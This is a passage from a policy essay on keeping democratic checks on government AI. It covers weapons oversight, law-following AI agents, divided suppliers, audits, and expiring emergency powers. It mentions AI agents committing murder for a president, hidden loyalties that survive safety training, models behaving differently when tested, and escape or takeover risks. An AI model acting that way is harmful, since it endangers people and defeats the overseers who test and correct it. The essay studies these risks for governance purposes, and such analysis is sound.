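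This rule therefore puts the United States at a greater disadvantage as the rival's weapons improve. The disadvantage from the surveillance ban hardly changes, because a faster Chinese missile doesn't make Americans' private messages any more useful to the Pentagon. A Chinese lead in AI might bring more hacking and more attempts to recruit spies, but better security at the laboratories would do more to prevent both than reading everyone's messages.

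The destroyer can defend itself without giving up human responsibility, because here too one officer can approve the whole engagement and answer for the limits she sets. In 2026 Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). A Senate committee approved such rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but in October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include robust ones in the defence bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) welcome the Senate's steps but find important gaps in the protection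 of civilians.

Military law already holds commanders responsible for unlawful orders, and in some cases for crimes they failed to prevent. But the person named as responsible for an AI system may have had no real control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such people "moral crumple zones", because they absorb the blame when a machine fails. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. A good rule would therefore also name the official who approved the weapon and the commander who decided where to use it.

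### AI that refuses illegal orders

Soldiers have a duty to refuse some illegal orders, and a court can punish them if they obey. O'Keefe et al. (2025) point out in *Law-Following AI* that nobody can send an AI to prison. They call AI agents that will break the law for their superiors "AI henchmen". In one of their scenarios, a president facing defeat secretly orders military AI agents to kill her opponent, and the agents hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge.

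One proposed safeguard is to require AI agents in government to be "law-following". The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* defines these as agents that refuse illegal orders and also refuse to carry out lawful orders by illegal means. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the proposal rests on the ordinary law of agency, under which a person who works for somebody else still has to obey the law. The same would apply to an AI agent.

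The law currently places no duties on AI agents, because they are not persons. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes making them "legal actors", with duties but no rights. Congress could then refuse to fund AI agents for policing, prosecution or surveillance until the government had shown, by an agreed method, that they obeyed a core set of laws. Congress has often used its control of spending this way, though not always successfully. In the 1980s it cut off military aid to the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but Reagan administration officials secretly found other money for them.

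The harder problem is deciding what the law requires. In 2002 Justice Department lawyers advised that waterboarding was legal. An AI trained to accept the president's interpretation would have accepted that advice, but one that ignored the president's interpretation might be overruling an elected official. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that a court might see their requirement as an intrusion on presidential power, though they see good arguments against that view. As a compromise, the AI could follow clear statutes and court rulings, and refer disputed questions to a judge before acting.

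Some harmful conduct is also legal. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that an action may be harmless when a person does it but harmful when AI does it at superhuman speed or scale. Amodei had the same worry about lawful surveillance. Obeying the law would therefore keep an AI from carrying out such surveillance only if the law banned it.

An AI that refuses illegal instructions would also make mistakes. Suppose a tax agency gives its AI 100,000 instructions a day, ten of them illegal, and the AI misjudges 1 percent of each kind. It would refuse about 1,000 lawful instructions and nearly all the illegal ones, so about 99 refusals in 100 would be wrong. If a lawyer spent 15 minutes reviewing each refusal, the agency would need about 32 lawyers. The agency could afford that, but the crew of a destroyer under attack couldn't wait for a legal review.

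The review would also help expose abuses. Fisher notes in *Liberty by Design* that human employees can alert the public to abuses even when they comply with illegal requests. An AI that silently refused would leave a corrupt official free to try another system. If every refusal were also reported to an independent inspector, the inspector would see the official's repeated attempts. Testers would still have to check AI systems for hidden loyalties, which standard safety training can fail to remove.

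### Several suppliers and divided access

A president who could give orders to every government AI through one office would need very few accomplices. To prevent this, Congress could require agencies to buy AI from several companies and keep control of their own systems. It could also require two officials from different agencies to approve any change in what the systems will refuse to do.

American nuclear forces have long used a two-person rule, under which nobody can handle or launch a weapon alone. It protects against a rogue officer but not against the president, who can order a launch without anyone else's consent. Dividing access to AI within the executive branch would have the same weakness unless access also required the consent of someone outside that branch.

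Leicht, in *Locked Down*, wants security policy to divide some power between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and outsiders. *The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay on constitutions for AGI, cites an ancient version of this idea from the Greek historian Polybius, who credited Rome's stability to consuls, senate and assemblies that could check one another.

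Having several suppliers gives thieves more places to steal from. If each had a 5 percent chance of losing its model to a rival in a given year, and these risks were independent, three suppliers would have a 14 percent chance of at least one theft. They would also duplicate work and divide scarce chips. But a fault or sabotage at one supplier would leave the others working. *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) argues that the United States can beat China at the frontier but not at centralisation, because concentrating power does an authoritarian government no harm at home.

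That is a good reason not to merge the suppliers now, but if China pulled ahead, officials would probably want to put all the best chips and researchers into one project. This safeguard is therefore one of the most likely to fail when people in a democracy are frightened.

Having several suppliers also helps little if all of them are afraid to refuse the government. Representative Sam Liccardo proposed an amendment to bar federal agencies from retaliating against companies that, to reduce risks to Americans, limit how others use their technology. The amendment failed along party lines in March 2026, according to Newsmax, at the start of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

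### Oversight inside secret programmes

Legislators and judges with security clearances can supervise a secret AI programme without revealing it to a rival. After the surveillance scandals of the 1970s, Congress created permanent intelligence committees and a special court to approve foreign intelligence surveillance.

These bodies depend heavily on what the agencies tell them. In an opinion made public in 2023, the court disclosed that the FBI had improperly searched a database of foreign intelligence more than 278,000 times. The court learned of the searches only after they had happened. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that CIA employees had improperly accessed computers used by Senate staff who were investigating the agency.

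AI makes better oversight possible if the overseers can use the systems themselves. A committee with its own engineers could give a copy of a tax agency's model 10,000 pairs of returns, identical except for signs of the taxpayer's politics, and compare how often it recommended an audit for each version. That would need some computing power and a few dozen staff with security clearances, which would cost very little compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars companies are spending on the race.

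### What audits, the White House accord and state laws require

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It sets out four layers of control over the most capable models:

- The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and for hacking they were not meant to do.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
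- An independent auditor or evaluator checks it as well.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

None of this is legally binding, because the accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It has no government-appointed auditor or single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." However, a clause quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* leaves room for binding rules: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

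State laws have more force. California's law, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects whistleblowers, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Developers must disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to hire any.

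New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but requires incident reports within 72 hours. Its fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even the larger fine is small for a company worth hundreds of billions, so the publicity may matter more. Congress could override both laws.

The usual weakness of audits is that the audited company pays the auditor. Esther Duflo and colleagues studied a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been hiring their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had others recheck some of their work. They reported in 2013 that these auditors were 80 percent less likely to pass a factory falsely, and that the factories then polluted less.

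Auditing AI is harder than measuring smoke, because experts still disagree about which tests matter and models can behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. But the same method of payment would suit AI audits. A small levy on AI companies could fund them, and a regulator could assign the auditors.

An audit's effect on the lead over China would depend on how long it delayed the developer. A three-week audit would use up about a tenth of a seven-month lead, and less if it began while the developer was still finishing the model. An audit with no deadline could use up the whole lead, and lawmakers would be tempted to drop it if China pulled ahead.

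### Emergency powers that expire

The United States has two kinds of expiry rule, and the kind that lets the president renew a power works much less well than the other. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents have kept the emergency over Iran in force since 1979. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto that decision, as Trump did in 2019 to keep his emergency at the Mexican border.

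Several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act needed a new vote of Congress to continue. In March 2020 the House and Senate failed to agree on an extension, and the powers lapsed. Emergency powers over AI should therefore expire unless the legislature votes to renew them.

Emergency powers can have time limits even in wartime, though officials may worry that a vital one will expire when it is needed. Britain won the Second World War under an emergency law that Parliament had to renew each year. South Korea faces a nuclear-armed enemy across its border, yet its constitution lets a majority of the National Assembly end martial law. The assembly did so in December 2024, less than three hours after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared it. Some of the soldiers he sent to the building were reluctant to use force, which would not be true of obedient machines.

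The same rule should apply to powers intended to make AI safer. *Congress Wants a Kill Switch for Rogue AI* (Dragu, 2026) reports on proposed legislation that would let the federal government shut down models that can cause catastrophic harm. Such a power might stop an escaped AI, but an administration could also use it against a company that had criticised the president. A shutdown order could expire after 14 days unless a judge extended it, like temporary restraining orders in federal courts.

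### Which limits a democracy can keep alone

A democracy can keep most of its domestic safeguards whatever China does. A surveillance ban, emergency powers that expire, oversight by people with security clearances, and law-following AI in civilian agencies give a rival almost nothing it could use in a war. The claim that a democracy must drop these safeguards to compete is therefore weak.

Agreement among allies would make audits and divided supply less of a burden. If the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU accepted one another's audits, a company could undergo one three-week audit instead of four. Allies could also share the cost of keeping several suppliers in business.

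Limits that give up a large military advantage usually need the rival to accept them too. A promise not to release self-spreading agents into power grids, or a slowdown in frontier AI, is much safer if the rival makes the same promise and each side can check on the other. If following a limit would lose a battle and the rival won't accept the same limit, a democracy should look for a better rule, such as requiring one officer's approval for a whole engagement.

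A safeguard may not survive even if it does little to weaken a country against its rivals. A government can abandon the surveillance ban because it wants to watch its opponents, and then blame competition with China. Such safeguards still depend on courts and legislatures willing to resist the executive.

### Restraint inside states and between them

The political scientist Daniel Deudney treats foreign attack and tyranny at home as parts of one problem. Drawing on republican thought from antiquity to the American founding, he argues in *Bounding Power* that people are insecure wherever nothing restrains violent power. This is true both under anarchy, where no authority protects them from one another, and under hierarchy, where nothing protects them from the authority. He calls the alternative "negarchy", an order in which the members restrain one another.

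Deudney's main historical example is the United States before the Civil War. *The Philadelphian system* (Deudney, 1995) argues that the union of 1787 to 1861 was neither a full state nor a group of independent ones. The federal government had no monopoly on legitimate violence, but the states weren't free to act as separate powers. This arrangement protected the states from foreign conquest, from war with one another and from a despotic central government.

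It also protected slavery, which many states practised, and ended in a war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers. Mutual restraint between governments does not by itself guarantee freedom for the people they rule.

Deudney thinks technology enlarges the area that needs this kind of order. Nuclear missiles can cross oceans in half an hour, so he believes political liberty now requires a world government based on mutual restraint. Inoguchi (2008), in his review of *Bounding Power*, objects that Deudney doesn't explain how to create one without the violence and rigid hierarchy he wants to avoid. The objection is serious, but states can restrain each other through arms control or inspections without a world government.

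Deudney and Devanshu Singh's 2024 essay *Bounding Superpowers* applies the theory to AI and links control of superintelligence to public safety and republican constitutionalism. Rendall and colleagues cite it among works on the danger that the first to reach superintelligence could take over the world. In Deudney's terms, such a takeover would replace anarchy between states with hierarchy. It would also threaten freedom inside the winning state, because a government that could defeat every foreign army could probably defeat its own citizens.

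The theory therefore gives democracies a reason to want some restraint on their own power as well as China's. The two kinds of restraint can support each other. If a legislature and outside auditors can see what a government's AI is doing, the government will find it harder to secretly break a promise to a rival. And a government that feels less threatened has a weaker case for emergency powers.

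Weakening the state too much would also be dangerous. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, governments, and free societies*, warn of both a "despotic Leviathan", a state that uses AGI to control its people, and an "absent Leviathan", a state that loses its legitimacy as private groups with AGI grow stronger. Safeguards that restrict the government but leave a few AI companies unrestricted could lead to an absent Leviathan.

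### Whether democracies can decide faster

In January 2026 the Pentagon ordered that it be able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. In the essay *The 30-Day problem*, Enow, a master's student at Oxford, asks whether democracies can keep such a pace without giving up the checks that define them. She writes that China's government could decide on a Monday to add a new model to its surveillance system and have it running nationwide by Friday. A democracy may need months for privacy reviews, procurement and legislative oversight.

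She proposes, among other things, that elected representatives set broad limits and let standing bodies of experts make quick technical decisions within them, subject to audit and review. The US Food and Drug Administration worked much like this during the pandemic. Pfizer applied for emergency authorisation of its Covid-19 vaccine on 20 November 2020. The agency's outside advisers discussed the data at a public meeting on 10 December, and the agency authorised the vaccine the next day, 21 days after the application. An AI regulator that worked as fast would meet the Pentagon's 30-day deadline.

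Delegation becomes undemocratic if experts decide how much danger the public should accept. Experts can judge whether a model would help an amateur make a pathogen, which is largely a technical question, but it is a political decision to accept a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe for a six-month lead over China, and voters should be able to remove whoever makes it. Congress should therefore set the acceptable level of risk and leave the experts to test whether a model exceeds it. The experts should give their reasons in public, or to a cleared committee if the details are secret, and their authority should lapse unless Congress renews it.

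Many experts on frontier models have worked for the companies that make them, and may be too sympathetic to the industry. Rules on shareholdings and later employment would help, but the government would also have to pay well enough to compete with those companies.

LawAI, in announcing an essay by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, says lawmakers face a dilemma because too much regulation could sacrifice the benefits of AI and too little could be disastrous for public safety and national security. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, warns that democratic institutions may struggle to govern innovation at machine speed, as Gultasli reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*.

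If models improved substantially every week, a 21-day review would always be out of date. Legislators would then have to decide in advance what should happen when a model crosses a set threshold, such as an automatic pause in its use until the experts had tested it. The same applies to decisions that must be made within seconds. Congress can't vote on whether a ship should fire at a missile, but it can decide beforehand which weapons may fire on their own and at which targets.
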